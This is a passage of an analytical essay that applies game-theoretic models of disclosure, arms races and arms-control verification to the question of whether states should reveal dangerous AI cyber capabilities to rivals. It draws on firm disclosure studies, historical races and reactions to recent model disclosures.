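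Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, study a big power facing a small one that may have built advanced weapons. The small power first decides whether to pay for a weapons programme, which may fail. It then decides whether to admit inspectors, who never make mistakes. Finally, the big power decides whether to attack. Its leader may be a hawk who always attacks, a dove who never does, or an opportunist who attacks only if the small power seems unarmed.

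An unarmed state would rather leave the opportunist guessing, a policy known as "deterrence by doubt". According to an account cited by Baliga and Sjöström, Saddam Hussein told his inner circle that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction but refused to remove the doubt, because he thought his enemies would then attack. The United States invaded in 2003 anyway. A state that does have weapons may also stay silent. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, the small power's leader may be "crazy", meaning more likely to, say, share the weapons with terrorists. Inspectors can verify that weapons exist but not what the leader is like, and a state that reveals its weapons may convince the big power that its leader is the dangerous kind. Unraveling fails because proof of strength also suggests bad intentions. An AI developer's home state might face the same problem if it proved that the developer's model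 could attack networks unaided, since others might ask why it had wanted them to know.

The model has one equilibrium in which the small power's capabilities are always revealed and another in which they never are. If they are always revealed, the small power always tries to build weapons, because an opportunist leading the big power will attack it if it is unarmed. Doubt gives it some protection without weapons, so it may be less likely to build them. When weapons are expensive enough, the big power prefers doubt too, even if its leader is an opportunist who sometimes errs for lack of information. When weapons are cheap, the small power is likely to build them either way, and the opportunist would rather have inspections. When they are so expensive that the small power wouldn't build them even if its capabilities were always revealed, the big power gains nothing by allowing doubt.

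For AI, this complicates the earlier conclusion that silence suggests high capability. A state with a weak model may stay silent so that its rival suspects a strong one. Suppose doubt is worth 0.2 to less capable states and nothing to highly capable ones. Both kinds then behave as if disclosure cost 0.3, so they stay silent equally often and the rival learns nothing about capability from their silence. To interpret silence, the rival has to judge whether the state would have more reason to hide strength or weakness. Doubt also deters a rival only if the suspected capability would, and it is unclear how far AI models deter rivals.

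In *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, Meirowitz and Sartori (2008) reach a broader conclusion from a model in which neither state starts with any secrets. Both build up their forces, then bargain, and fight if the bargaining fails. Each has an incentive to keep the other guessing about its exact strength, even though this creates a risk of war. Meirowitz and Sartori argue that this helps explain why states spend so much on secrecy and so often disagree about who is stronger.

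*Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* (Lindsey, 2015) describes a model in which the risk of war disappears if states can prove their strength perfectly. Lindsey argues that states may still prefer to conceal their strength, even when proof is free. Soldiers have sometimes found very easy ways to prove their strength. In 1862, during the American Civil War, the Union commander at Munfordville, Kentucky, refused to surrender until he knew that the Confederate force was as large as it claimed. A Confederate general let him ride along the lines and count the guns, and the commander surrendered without another battle.

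Proof of this kind is less attractive when it helps the opponent choose a better defence. In Lindsey's model, an attacker can use an obvious attack or an alternative whose prospects only it knows, and the defender must choose which to guard against. Suppose the obvious attack succeeds 30% of the time if the defender guards against it and half the time if not. A strong attacker, whose alternative is better, wins about 83% of the time if the defender guards against the obvious attack, but only 50% if the defender knows about the alternative and prepares for it. Revealing the alternative might bring the attacker a better peace settlement, but the improvement may not make up for the lost surprise.

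Weak states gain from concealment too. In 1943 the Allies had no realistic plan to invade Greece, but they made the Germans fear an invasion there, which drew forces away from Sicily, the real target. Similarly, a state that doesn't say which kinds of cyberattack its model is good at may force its rival to spread its defences across all of them, even if the model is weak at most. Since strong and weak states both have this reason for silence, the rival can't treat silence as a sure sign of strength or weakness.

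### Evidence from firms

Too few states have advanced AI models, and their decisions are too secret, for a statistical test of these ideas. The best evidence on whether proprietary costs suppress disclosure comes from companies, and it doesn't fit the theory neatly. Kim, Taylor and Verrecchia (2021) quote a review in which Berger writes that even widely accepted results, such as the finding that these costs suppress disclosure, "do not seem to hold up to close scrutiny".

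Kim, Taylor and Verrecchia argue that the results are mixed because the cost of disclosure often rises with how much a manager knows. A manager running a large investment project is more likely to have private information about the company's prospects. Investors realise this and become more suspicious of silence, which pushes the manager to disclose. But competitors could also learn more from a report on a large project, which discourages disclosure. They therefore predict that disclosure first rises and then falls as projects get larger.

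In one of their illustrative cases, a company's value lies between 0 and 1, and the cost of disclosure is half the probability that the manager is informed. When that probability is 0.2, the manager discloses about 9% of the time. This rises to about 16% at 0.5, then falls to about 13% at 0.8 and to zero at 1, where the cost is 0.5 and no one discloses, as in the table above. When others already know that a state has tested its model, they can't become more suspicious by thinking it knows more. Any further rise in the cost then only discourages disclosure, so the states with the most to hide should disclose least.

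They tested the prediction on 45,401 yearly observations of companies that file reports with US regulators, covering 2004 to 2016. In 53% of these, management issued a forecast, such as one of earnings or sales. The likelihood of a forecast rose with investment, measured as a share of the company's property and equipment, until investment reached the average, then fell. Both the rise and the fall were statistically significant after adjustment for differences such as size, debt, profitability and industry. The same pattern appeared with forecasts of capital spending and with announcements about products and markets.

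A second test, with 44,235 observations, looked at how much a company depended on major customers, whom a competitor might try to win over. Forecasts again became more common and then less common as this dependence grew. Finding the same pattern in two settings makes a coincidence less likely. But neither test measured the proprietary cost directly, and companies that invest heavily or rely on a few customers may differ from others in ways the adjustments missed.

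Their figures on redacted contracts are a closer match for a state that others know has tested its model. US companies have to file important contracts with the regulator but can sometimes black out details, so readers can see that something is missing and know that the company has it. The share of contracts with redactions grew steadily with the share of sales that went to major customers, with no initial rise in openness. Smith lists other studies in which managers withheld information they clearly had, including one by Gow, Larcker and Zakolyukina, who found that managers on calls with investors sometimes refuse to answer questions about amounts, places and dates.

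These studies support the prediction that higher proprietary costs produce more silence, even when everyone knows there is something to hide. But they are little help in estimating how much silence to expect from a state. A company that lies in its filings faces lawsuits and regulators, so readers can generally believe what it discloses, while a state's report is harder to check. A state that reveals too much may also lose a military advantage it can't buy back, whereas a company may lose a customer. That suggests states will stay silent more often than companies.

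Smith also reports that managers often volunteer bad news, which the threshold models don't explain. They may do this to gain a reputation for candour or to avoid being sued for hiding the news. No court can punish a government for hiding bad news, but a government that expects to deal with the same allies for decades may well care about its reputation. If it has reported unwelcome results before, its allies have some reason to believe that a missing report reflects a real security concern.

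## Estimating whether a warning will speed up the rival

To estimate the proprietary cost, a state has to predict how its rival will respond to a report. The most damaging response is often pursuit, a rival's decision to speed up its own work after learning of another's result. Ding models how often pursuit follows a warning that proves a hazard exists and reveals nothing else. The model concerns two AI laboratories, so it needs some adjustment to apply to two states.

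### The sender, the rival and the hazard

One laboratory, the sender, tests its AI model and either finds proof of a dangerous capability or doesn't. The sender also knows whether its research is advanced, but the rival can't see this. If the sender finds proof, it can either publish a warning that anyone can verify or stay silent. If it finds none, it stays silent because it has nothing to prove. After a warning, outside defenders repair what they can, and the rival either keeps to its schedule or accelerates, for example by starting a training run early.

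The rival gains more from accelerating against an advanced sender, as long as it still has a chance to catch up. Call the gain v_H if the sender is advanced and v_L if it isn't. Accelerating costs c, plus a further h once the hazard is confirmed, because rushing makes an accident more likely and the rival would suffer from it too. The rival breaks even when it puts the chance that the sender is advanced at

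u = (c + h − v_L) / (v_H − v_L).

For example, if v_H = 10, v_L = 0, c = 3 and h = 2, then u = 0.5, and the rival gains from pursuit only if it thinks the sender is more likely than not to be advanced.

A warning is worth b to the sender, including the value it places on the repairs and any outside reward, such as good publicity or a subsidy. Preparing the warning, which includes checking the evidence and removing sensitive details, takes effort k, which is equally likely to be any value from 0 to C. An advanced sender loses K_H from pursuit, and a less advanced one loses K_L. K_H is larger because an advanced sender has a lead to lose.

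If the rival pursues a share x of warnings, an advanced sender expects to lose K_H·x by warning. It therefore warns only when k is below b − K_H·x, so it reports a share (b − K_H·x)/C of the hazards it finds. A less advanced sender reports a share (b − K_L·x)/C.

The last symbol, q, is the share of advanced projects among those that find the hazard. Ding assumes that this share is lower among projects that don't find it, and that the rival would keep to its schedule if it heard nothing.

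### Why the rival pursues only some warnings

Let q = 0.6, u = 0.5, K_H = 2, K_L = 1 and C = 10. Suppose 1,000 projects have found the hazard and 600 of them are advanced. The first case has b = 1.

If the rival never pursued, a tenth of each group would warn. Advanced senders would then send 60% of the warnings, above the rival's break-even point of 50%, so the rival would do better to pursue. If it pursued half of all warnings, an advanced sender would expect to lose 2 × 0.5 = 1, which cancels the whole benefit of warning, so no advanced sender would warn and the rival would have no reason to pursue.

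The two sides reach equilibrium when the rival pursues a quarter of warnings. Advanced projects then warn at a rate of (1 − 0.5)/10 = 0.05 and the others at (1 − 0.25)/10 = 0.075. That makes 30 warnings from the 600 advanced projects and 30 from the other 400. The rival therefore believes a warning has a 50% chance of coming from an advanced project, so it is indifferent between pursuing and waiting.

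In general, when q is greater than u, the rival pursues a share x = b/b† of warnings, where

b† = K_H + (1 − q)·u·(K_H − K_L) / (q − u).

In the example, b† = 2 + (0.4 × 0.5 × 1)/0.1 = 4. Once b reaches b†, the rival pursues every warning. When q is at most u, the rival pursues none, because even a randomly chosen project with the hazard is too unlikely to be advanced.

No government would decide to pursue exactly a quarter of warnings, but Ding shows that the model behaves much the same if rivals differ in how much acceleration would cost them, perhaps because some have spare computing power. The sender can then treat x as the chance that its rival is ready to pursue.

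When b is no greater than K_L, as at b = 1, there is also an equilibrium in which nobody warns, because the rival would take any warning as proof of advanced progress and pursue the capability. Ding regards this equilibrium as fragile. Less advanced senders would gain from warning under a wider range of rival reactions than more advanced senders would, so the rival should infer that an unexpected warning came from a less advanced sender. Two governments with no history of exchanging warnings might not make that inference.

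### What happens when outsiders reward warnings

If an outside reward raises b from 1 to 2, both reporting rates double, to 0.1 and 0.15, and the rival pursues half of all warnings instead of a quarter. There are twice as many warnings and each is twice as likely to be pursued, so the rival pursues four times as many.

Ding also estimates the effect on safety, assuming that an accident would harm both laboratories. In Ding's illustration, each warning lowers the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points because defenders act on it, and each pursuit raises that chance by 4 points. The table applies these figures to the 1,000 projects.

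| Value of a warning to the sender (b) | Warnings | Share from advanced senders | Warnings the rival pursues | Expected accidents prevented, after subtracting those caused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | Half | 15 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 120 | Half | 60 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 180 | Half | 135 | 0 |
| 4 | 240 | Half | 240 | −2.4 |

An official who counts reports would call the first increase a success, since warnings doubled. Checking their accuracy would turn up nothing wrong, because every warning proves a real hazard. Nor would it help to check whether the reward had attracted a different kind of sender. If the rival had gone on pursuing only a quarter of warnings, the higher reward would have drawn in enough advanced senders to raise their share to 56%. The rival responds by pursuing more often, which drives some of them back into silence until the share returns to half. The official sees twice the warnings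 from the same mix of senders, while the rival has sped up 45 more times and the world is no safer. (If rivals' costs differ, the advanced share does rise, but by less than it would if the rival didn't react.)

To detect the problem, Ding recommends comparing the rival's actions with the schedule it had before the warning, and distinguishing a push for new capability from purely defensive steps. Ding also suggests that an oversight body or outside evaluator keep a confidential log of all test results, which would show what kinds of findings the senders hold back.

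Rewards can sometimes help. In the example, net accident prevention peaks at about 1.35 when b = 1.5, and a sender that cares little about accidents might never reach that level without a reward. But warnings do more harm than good once b passes 3.

A sender is safer to trust if it gets no outside reward for warning. It must do the work of preparing the warning and accept the risk that the rival will pursue the capability, and it gains only a lower chance of an accident that would hurt it too. It would not send the warning unless doing so prevented more accidents than the pursuit caused. Ding therefore concludes that unrewarded voluntary warnings reduce accident risk on balance. The conclusion fails if pursuit endangers people whose losses the sender ignores, as it might when a warning protects the sender's own citizens but the rival's rushed work threatens everyone else.

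If every project had to publish its hazards, this safeguard would disappear because advanced senders could no longer withhold warnings. The rival would assign a probability of 0.6 to a sender being advanced, so it would pursue all 1,000 warnings. Under the table's assumptions, there would be ten more accidents than if nobody warned.

### Adding a confidential channel

A sender might instead tell defenders in confidence. If this were the only channel, nothing leaked, and the warnings reached the same defenders as public ones, the rival would learn nothing and have no reason to accelerate. At b = 2, the sender would report a fifth of all hazards, which would prevent 6 accidents, compared with 1.2 under public warnings.

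Confidential reports may reach fewer defenders, so a sender may want to keep the public option as well. Suppose a confidential report lowers the chance of an accident by 2 percentage points instead of 3, and is therefore worth 1.75 to the sender instead of 2. Less advanced senders continue to warn in public. If the rival pursued half of public warnings as before, advanced senders would all use confidential reports instead, and the rival would gain nothing from pursuing the public warnings that remained.

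Pursuit falls until an advanced sender does equally well through either channel, when the expected loss from pursuit equals the 0.25 it gives up by reporting in confidence. With K_H = 2, the rival then pursues one public warning in eight. Out of the 1,000 projects, 150 now warn publicly and 30 confidentially. The rival pursues about 19 warnings instead of 60, and the net number of accidents prevented rises from 1.2 to about 4.4. The effect is even larger in Ding's own example, where pursuit falls from about 61% of public warnings to 8%.

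Most senders still report in public, and half of the public warnings still come from advanced senders. The confidential channel works mainly by making it easier for advanced senders to stop reporting in public, so it has no effect if it is worth too little for them to ever use it.

### When the lead is too large to catch

This analysis assumes that the rival can gain by hurrying. If an advanced sender's lead is insurmountable, the rival gains less by hurrying than it would against a less advanced sender (v_H < v_L), so news of progress discourages the rival. Advanced senders are then more willing than others to warn.

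In *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race*, Kocourek finds that a firm gains from revealing a breakthrough only if its rival hasn't revealed one and research is costly. This is presumably because a rival with cheap research saves little by giving up.

Deterrence of this kind is probably rarer between states than between firms. A firm that comes second to a patent may get nothing, but an army that is second to build a model for finding software flaws can still use the model, so it may carry on even when it has no hope of taking the lead.

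### From laboratories to states

Several features of the model may not hold for governments, and most of the exceptions make pursuit more likely.

A military cyber command may want a dangerous capability as a weapon, whereas Ding treats proof of the capability as a reason for caution. If confirmation adds 1 to the value of accelerating instead of subtracting 2, u falls from 0.5 to 0.2 and b† falls from 4 to 2.2. At b = 1, the rival would then pursue about 45% of warnings instead of 25%.

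A company may decide to publish a warning, but its home state bears the loss if a foreign military catches up. If companies ignored that loss, advanced ones would have no reason to withhold warnings, and in the example the rival would pursue every warning. This gives a government some reason to review what its companies publish, but one that exaggerates the loss would suppress useful warnings.

Reports also tend to contain more than the bare hazard, as Anthropic's did when it published test scores for Mythos Preview.

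A warning will also speed up the rival less if the rival is already working at full speed or knows from its spies how advanced the sender is.

Chinese reactions to Mythos Preview offer a partial test. *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the cybersecurity firm 360 announced what it called a domestic answer on 24 June, eleven weeks after Anthropic's disclosure. According to *Mutually assured disruption?* (Shen, 2026), the company's founder, Zhou Hongyi, called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" that China must not leave solely in American hands. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September the head of China's Ministry of State Security, Chen Yixin, named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities.

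Chen's article is good evidence that a rival state's officials draw conclusions about capability from what American companies reveal. The evidence that disclosure leads a rival to pursue the capability is weaker. A security company like 360 can profit from comparing its product to a famous one, and 360 had probably started earlier, since eleven weeks is a short time to build such a system from nothing. Nobody outside the company can tell how much the disclosure sped up the work without knowing its previous schedule.

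Experiments can at least show how people behave in a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants played in pairs. In each round, they chose between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. Each unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

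The researchers had predicted that people would take fewer risks when the maximum was higher, but found no significant difference between 60% and 90%. Participants' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either. But other things being equal, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just made one. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, though this result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses.

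Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their original predictions had failed, so the patterns need a new test. They also come from individuals playing for small stakes. Still, they suggest that a rival may respond more to a report that the sender is cutting corners than to one about how dangerous the technology is.

### When both sides know where they stand

A rival can get a military capability sooner by pursuing it, but it can also save time by taking less care. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) studies how much care two states take in a race for a dangerous military technology, and whether they take more when each knows the other's capability.

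Each state has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its performance is its capability minus its safety, so choosing more safety slows it down. The winner deploys the technology. If its safety is 0.7, deployment succeeds with probability 0.7 and otherwise causes a disaster that hits both states equally.

Success is worth 1 to the winner and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If the rival wins and succeeds, the loser gets 1 − η, where η measures enmity. At η = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A state with safety s, facing a rival with safety s′ and winning with probability P, therefore expects

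P·s + (1 − P)·(1 − η)·s′.

The chance of winning depends on the lead in performance, d, through a contest function:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−m·d)).

Here m is decisiveness, or how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 55% of the time if m = 1, 77% if m = 6 and 98% if m = 20. When m is low, luck matters so much that a state gains little by cutting corners, so the danger usually rises with decisiveness.

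Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three conditions. With no information, neither state knows its own capability or its rival's. With private information, each knows only its own. With public information, each knows both.

Public information has two opposing effects, which are easiest to see when m is so high that the better performer always wins. Let η = 0.9, and suppose the leader is ahead by 0.45 in capability. To overtake a leader with safety s, the laggard must cut its own safety to just under s − 0.45. It would then win and expect about s − 0.45, but it expects 0.1s if it lets the leader win. These are equal at s = 0.5, which is the highest safety the leader can choose without making it worthwhile for the laggard to overtake. In general, the leader's safety is the capability gap divided by η, up to a maximum of 1.

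When capabilities are public and the gap is 0.9 or more, the leader can be completely safe, and the race causes no disaster. If the gap is only 0.09, the leader's safety falls to 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90%. When capabilities are private, neither state can adjust its safety to the gap. A state with a capability of 1.4 chooses a safety of about 0.74 whether its rival is far behind or level with it, which leaves a 26% chance of disaster if it wins. Making capabilities public removes that risk when the states are far apart and more than triples it when they are nearly level.

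Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, had already analysed this fully decisive case. They concluded that information tends to make races more dangerous, which they called surprising. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity (η) | Range of capability (μ) | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
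| 0.9 | 1.44 | 20% | 49% | 49% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Public information is more dangerous than private information in the top row and safer in the bottom row, where enmity is lower and capability matters less. In the middle row, the average risks are almost identical. A state that knows roughly how large the gap is should therefore give it more weight than the averages.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the middle row's values of η and μ but let luck affect who wins. In their simulations, disaster risk is lower when capabilities are public than when they are private, unless decisiveness (m) is above 6. As decisiveness falls, two states that know they are close see that cutting corners gains them little, and both quickly become safer. When capabilities are private, a weak state keeps cutting corners because it fears it is behind, and luck gives it a better chance of winning and deploying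 something dangerous.

The no-information condition is never more dangerous than the private-information one, but this is little help to a state that has already tested its models. In every condition, the danger grows with the enmity between the states. It is also greater if the loser's safety precautions matter as well as the winner's, because each state then bears less of the harm from its own carelessness. This may be closer to the situation with AI, since a state can deploy its models without having won the race.

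### Four races from history

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with four cases, including the US missile buildup of the late 1950s. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. The United States thought it was far behind and rushed to build its own. In 1961 it learned that the Soviets had 4, while it had 40. Because the size of the Soviet arsenal was private information, the United States had acted as if it were desperate to catch up when it was in fact ahead.

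The launch of Sputnik the same year was a public demonstration by a rival that was only slightly ahead. President Eisenhower then sped up the American satellite programme, which had been a low priority. The United States launched its first satellite four months after Sputnik.

South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret from the 1970s without setting off an arms race. Most members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty are publicly and hopelessly behind the nuclear powers, but they accept this and don't try to catch up.

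The missile race is the most useful case for someone deciding whether to disclose, because it shows that secrecy can also speed up a rival. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the race. But proof that the Soviet Union had only a handful of missiles would have exposed its weakness to a stronger enemy, which helps explain why Khrushchev preferred to bluff. South Africa is a poor match for the model, since it was not competing with the superpowers to be first. The four cases also differ in many ways besides information and the size of the gap, so they illustrate the argument more than they test it.

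### Choosing between the models

In the models, a close rival is the most dangerous state to warn. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related model of technology races, also finds that a trailing state cuts corners when it is highly adversarial and close to the leader, but not when it is weak or only moderately adversarial.

Ding's model and the one by Emery-Xu and colleagues differ on the effect of silence. In Ding's model, the rival keeps to its schedule until it hears a warning, so silence never speeds it up. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, a state that knows nothing about its rival may already be cutting corners out of fear, and information can calm it. But this second model takes the information as given. No state chooses whether to disclose, so the model leaves out the selection that makes Ding's warnings less alarming than they first appear. Its public condition also requires both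 states to be open, so none of its three conditions covers a state that reports alone, which tells its rival about the gap without learning about it in return.

A more recent model, in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), adds another argument for openness. Two firms continuously adjust their speed, and there is a risk of disaster whenever the leading firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle. Each may hold back because it wants to avoid disaster and knows the other can respond if it races ahead. Restraint is harder to sustain if new capabilities stay hidden for a time, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. A warning that speeds up the rival somewhat today could therefore still be worth giving if regular openness helps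 both sides hold back later.

To decide which model fits, an analyst would need evidence on these points:

| What to observe | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| How the rival spends when it has no news | Steady spending fits Ding's model. Spending that follows worst-case estimates suggests that secrecy is already fuelling the race |
| How large the rival thinks the gap is | A small gap favours pursuit and corner-cutting. A large one may discourage the rival |
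| Whether it has unused chips, staff or money | Without them it can't speed up much, but it can still cut corners |
| Whether experts agree on the remaining steps and how long they will take | Agreement suggests high decisiveness, which makes public knowledge more dangerous |
| How it reacted to earlier proof of a hazard | New precautions suggest that it fears accidents. New weapons programmes suggest that it wants the capability |
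| How soon each side notices and answers the other's moves | Quick responses make mutual restraint easier to sustain |

Decisiveness is the hardest of these to judge, but the history of the atomic bomb suggests what to look for. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the range was narrow enough for the United States to forecast fairly accurately when it would have a bomb. It spent heavily and, Emery-Xu and colleagues argue, gave less weight to safety.

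Developers have steadily improved their AI models by adding computing power, which suggests that a lead in resources fairly reliably produces a lead in performance. But it is less clear what would count as winning, and a lead that lasts only months may not decide the race. A government that believes the race is nearly decided will see more danger in revealing a narrow lead than one that expects the lead to change hands several times, even if both have the same test results.

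## Testing whether an agreement can be both checkable and safe

Unlike a state that sends a single warning, one that signs an agreement to report its safety results has to keep reporting, and the other side needs some way to tell whether the reports are honest and complete. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) suggests that verification could give the two countries more room to cooperate on cross-border risks. The two countries agreed in September 2026 to set up an AI safety channel (Fortune, *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026), but a channel alone leaves each government free to choose what it says.

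Coe and Vaynman built their model of arms control to find out when rivals can accept something stricter. In the model, there must be enough monitoring to keep the monitored state from cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would do better by using what it has learned than by keeping the agreement.

### How the game runs

Two states, A and B, divide a disputed benefit worth 1 in each period. A payoff next period is worth only a fraction δ of the same payoff now, so the whole stream of benefits is worth 1/(1 − δ). B may try to arm, and A may monitor B. Each period has four steps:

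1. A either starts a costly conflict, which ends the game, or offers B a share of the benefit.
2. B opens itself to monitoring or stays closed, then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection also leads to conflict.
3. If B accepts, it decides in secret whether to pay k for an attempt to arm, which succeeds with probability λ. Everyone learns of a success at once, and A has to make better offers from then on.
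4. If the attempt fails, A detects it with probability τ_c if B is closed and with a higher probability, τ_o, if B is open.

"Conflict" here covers anything costly that A might do to preserve its power, including invasion, limited strikes, sanctions and building more weapons. B can open up by admitting inspectors, allowing flights overhead or sending reports. This makes cheating easier to catch, but it may also improve A's prospects in a conflict and worsen B's.

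The table lists the main quantities, with illustrative values.

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| 1/(1 − δ) | Total value the two states can divide | 10 (δ = 0.9) |
| k | Cost to B of one attempt to arm | 0.19 |
| λ | Chance that one attempt succeeds | 0.1 |
| A_c | A's value from conflict if B is closed | 4 |
| A_o | A's value from conflict if B is open | 4 or more |
| B_c | B's value from conflict if it is closed and unarmed | 4 |
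| B_n | B's value from conflict once it has armed | 8 |

### What happens without a deal

With no deal, A offers B only enough to keep it from choosing conflict, which is worth 4 to B. An attempt to arm costs B 0.19 and has an expected gain of 0.9 × 0.1 × (8 − 4) = 0.36, so B keeps trying until it succeeds. Its attempts cost 0.19/(1 − 0.9 × 0.9) = 1 on average, which leaves 9 to divide. A therefore gets 5 if it tolerates the arming and 4 if it starts a conflict, so it tolerates the arming. If conflict were less destructive and gave A 5.5, A would choose it.

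B stays closed throughout, even though A knows that B is arming. Coe and Vaynman point out that B refuses inspections because they would damage its prospects in a conflict, not because it wants to hide the arming. A refusal to admit inspectors is therefore weaker evidence of a violation than the unraveling argument implies.

### Closed deals

The cost of B's arming is pure waste that a deal could avoid. In a closed deal, B promises not to arm, A makes more generous offers in return, and A checks that B is complying using only its own spies, satellites and intercepted messages. If A catches B cheating, both go back to acting as they would without a deal.

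Let S be the surplus that the deal creates, which is 10 − 5 − 4 = 1 in the illustration, and let V be what B would get without a deal, which is 4. A closed deal is possible if and only if

δ[λ + τ_c(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(B_n − V) − k.

The right side is B's temptation to cheat, which is the expected gain from an attempt minus its cost. The left side is the most that B can expect to lose by cheating. A can offer B at most the whole surplus as a reward for complying, and B loses that reward if the attempt succeeds and becomes public, or if it fails and A detects it.

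With the illustrative values, the temptation is 0.36 − 0.19 = 0.17 and the expected loss is 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9τ_c). A closed deal therefore works if A's own intelligence would catch at least about 10% of failed attempts. This minimum is the transparency requirement, the lowest level of monitoring at which cheating isn't worthwhile. If arming would leave B with 9 in a conflict instead of 8, the requirement rises to about 21%.

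How much monitoring an agreement needs also depends on its terms. Coe and Vaynman note that a state with advanced nuclear technology needs closer monitoring under a complete ban than under a limit of a hundred weapons, because a few secret weapons matter more when the other side expects none. By the same reasoning, an AI agreement that left both sides with strong cyber capabilities might need less monitoring than one that tried to eliminate them.

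### Open deals

If A's own intelligence is not enough to check B's compliance, B can help by letting A see more. An open deal must meet the same condition on secret cheating, with τ_o in place of τ_c, and must also keep either state from openly abandoning it.

B could shut the inspectors out and then try to arm. A would notice immediately, but it would have to respond without the advantages that inspections gave it. With the illustrative values, this option is worth about 4.19 to B from the next period on, so the deal must give B at least that much. A can then get no more than 10 − 4.19 = 5.81. If inspections would give A more than 5.81 in a conflict, no division of the benefit keeps both states in the deal. In symbols, a deal requires

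A_o + [λB_n + (1 − λ)V − k/δ] ≤ 1/(1 − δ),

where the term in square brackets is the 4.19 that B can get by closing and then arming.

In this illustration, inspections can raise A's conflict value from 4 to 5.81 before the deal breaks down. Up to 5, A has no reason to use the extra advantage, because it gets 5 without a deal. Between 5 and 5.81, A would want to exploit what it has learned, but a large enough share of the benefit can deter it. In that range, A would also punish cheating by starting a conflict while B is still open, which changes how much detection the deal needs.

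The security requirement is the highest level of monitoring at which the inspecting side still prefers the agreement to exploiting what it learns. An open deal is possible only if the transparency requirement is no higher than the security requirement. A government can therefore start by checking whether each side's own intelligence meets the transparency requirement. If it does, a closed deal is enough. If not, the two sides can look for a level of cooperation that meets both requirements. If no such level exists, they cannot make a deal.

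### Why secrecy about arming is not enough to prevent a deal

Coe and Vaynman prove that if transparency makes cheating easier to catch but does not affect the outcome of a conflict, some level of imperfect monitoring always supports a deal, no matter how tempting cheating is.

The result holds even if B could arm quickly and decisively while A could respond only slowly, because A faces the same danger without a deal. If A can watch B closely enough, a breach leaves A where it would have been anyway, with B arming, A aware of it and A responding just as slowly. The deal therefore leaves A no worse off militarily, and it saves both states the expense of arming for as long as it lasts. The proof does assume short periods, so that B can make only modest progress before A can react.

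B could remove A's fear of cheating by admitting inspectors, so that fear can't by itself explain why arms control is rare. A commitment problem keeps B from admitting them. A may intend to keep the agreement when it signs, but once inspectors have shown it where B is weak, A may gain more by attacking or counter-arming, and nothing can hold it to a promise not to. B foresees this and refuses the inspections. A then can't tell whether B is arming, so it won't make concessions, and both suffer an arms race or a war.

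An AI report creates the same difficulty. A rival that has read how a model's safeguards fail cannot forget it, and a clause banning use of the information would be almost impossible to enforce.

### A simplified example

This simplified example leaves out the repeated bargaining to make the two requirements easier to compare. B is deterred from cheating if A's chance of detecting it, p, is at least 0.6. A's payoff is 5 if it keeps the deal and 4 + a × p if it exploits what it learns. The number a measures how much more militarily useful information A gets as detection improves.

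| Chance of detection (p) | Does B comply? | A's value from exploiting, a = 1.25 | A's value from exploiting, a = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | No | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | No | 4.63 | 5.25 |
| 0.6 | Yes | 4.75 | 5.5 |
| 0.8 | Yes | 5 | 6 |
| 1 | Yes | 5.25 | 6.5 |

B is deterred only if p is at least 0.6. When a = 1.25, A keeps the deal as long as p is no more than 0.8, so any p from 0.6 to 0.8 works. When a = 2.5, A keeps the deal only if p is no more than 0.4, which is too low to deter B, so no deal exists. When a is about 1.67, A's limit is 0.6, so that is the only value of p that works.

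Splitting the difference would fail here. If a = 2.5 and A and B settle on p = 0.5, halfway between what A demands and what B can safely allow, B gains by cheating and A gains by exploiting.

They would do better to change the values that determine the requirements. If the deal were worth 5.5 to A instead of 5, A would stay in it for any p up to 0.6, which is just enough. Choosing a limit that B had less reason to break might lower the transparency requirement to 0.4, which would also just work. Inspections that revealed half as much for the same chance of detection would reduce a from 2.5 to 1.25 and leave some room for error.

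### When both sides report

Having two states report to each other does not necessarily solve the problem, even if each learns as much as it gives away. Coe and Vaynman extend the model to let both states arm and monitor, and find that a deal is impossible if the tradeoff is too severe for either of them.

Disclosure is still dangerous when it is mutual, because either state can cut off the other's access first and then act on what it has already learned. An agreement has to give each state at least as much as it could get by leaving. If one could get 5.5 out of 10 by leaving and the other 4.8, together they would need 10.3, which is more than the 10 available, so no agreement can satisfy both.

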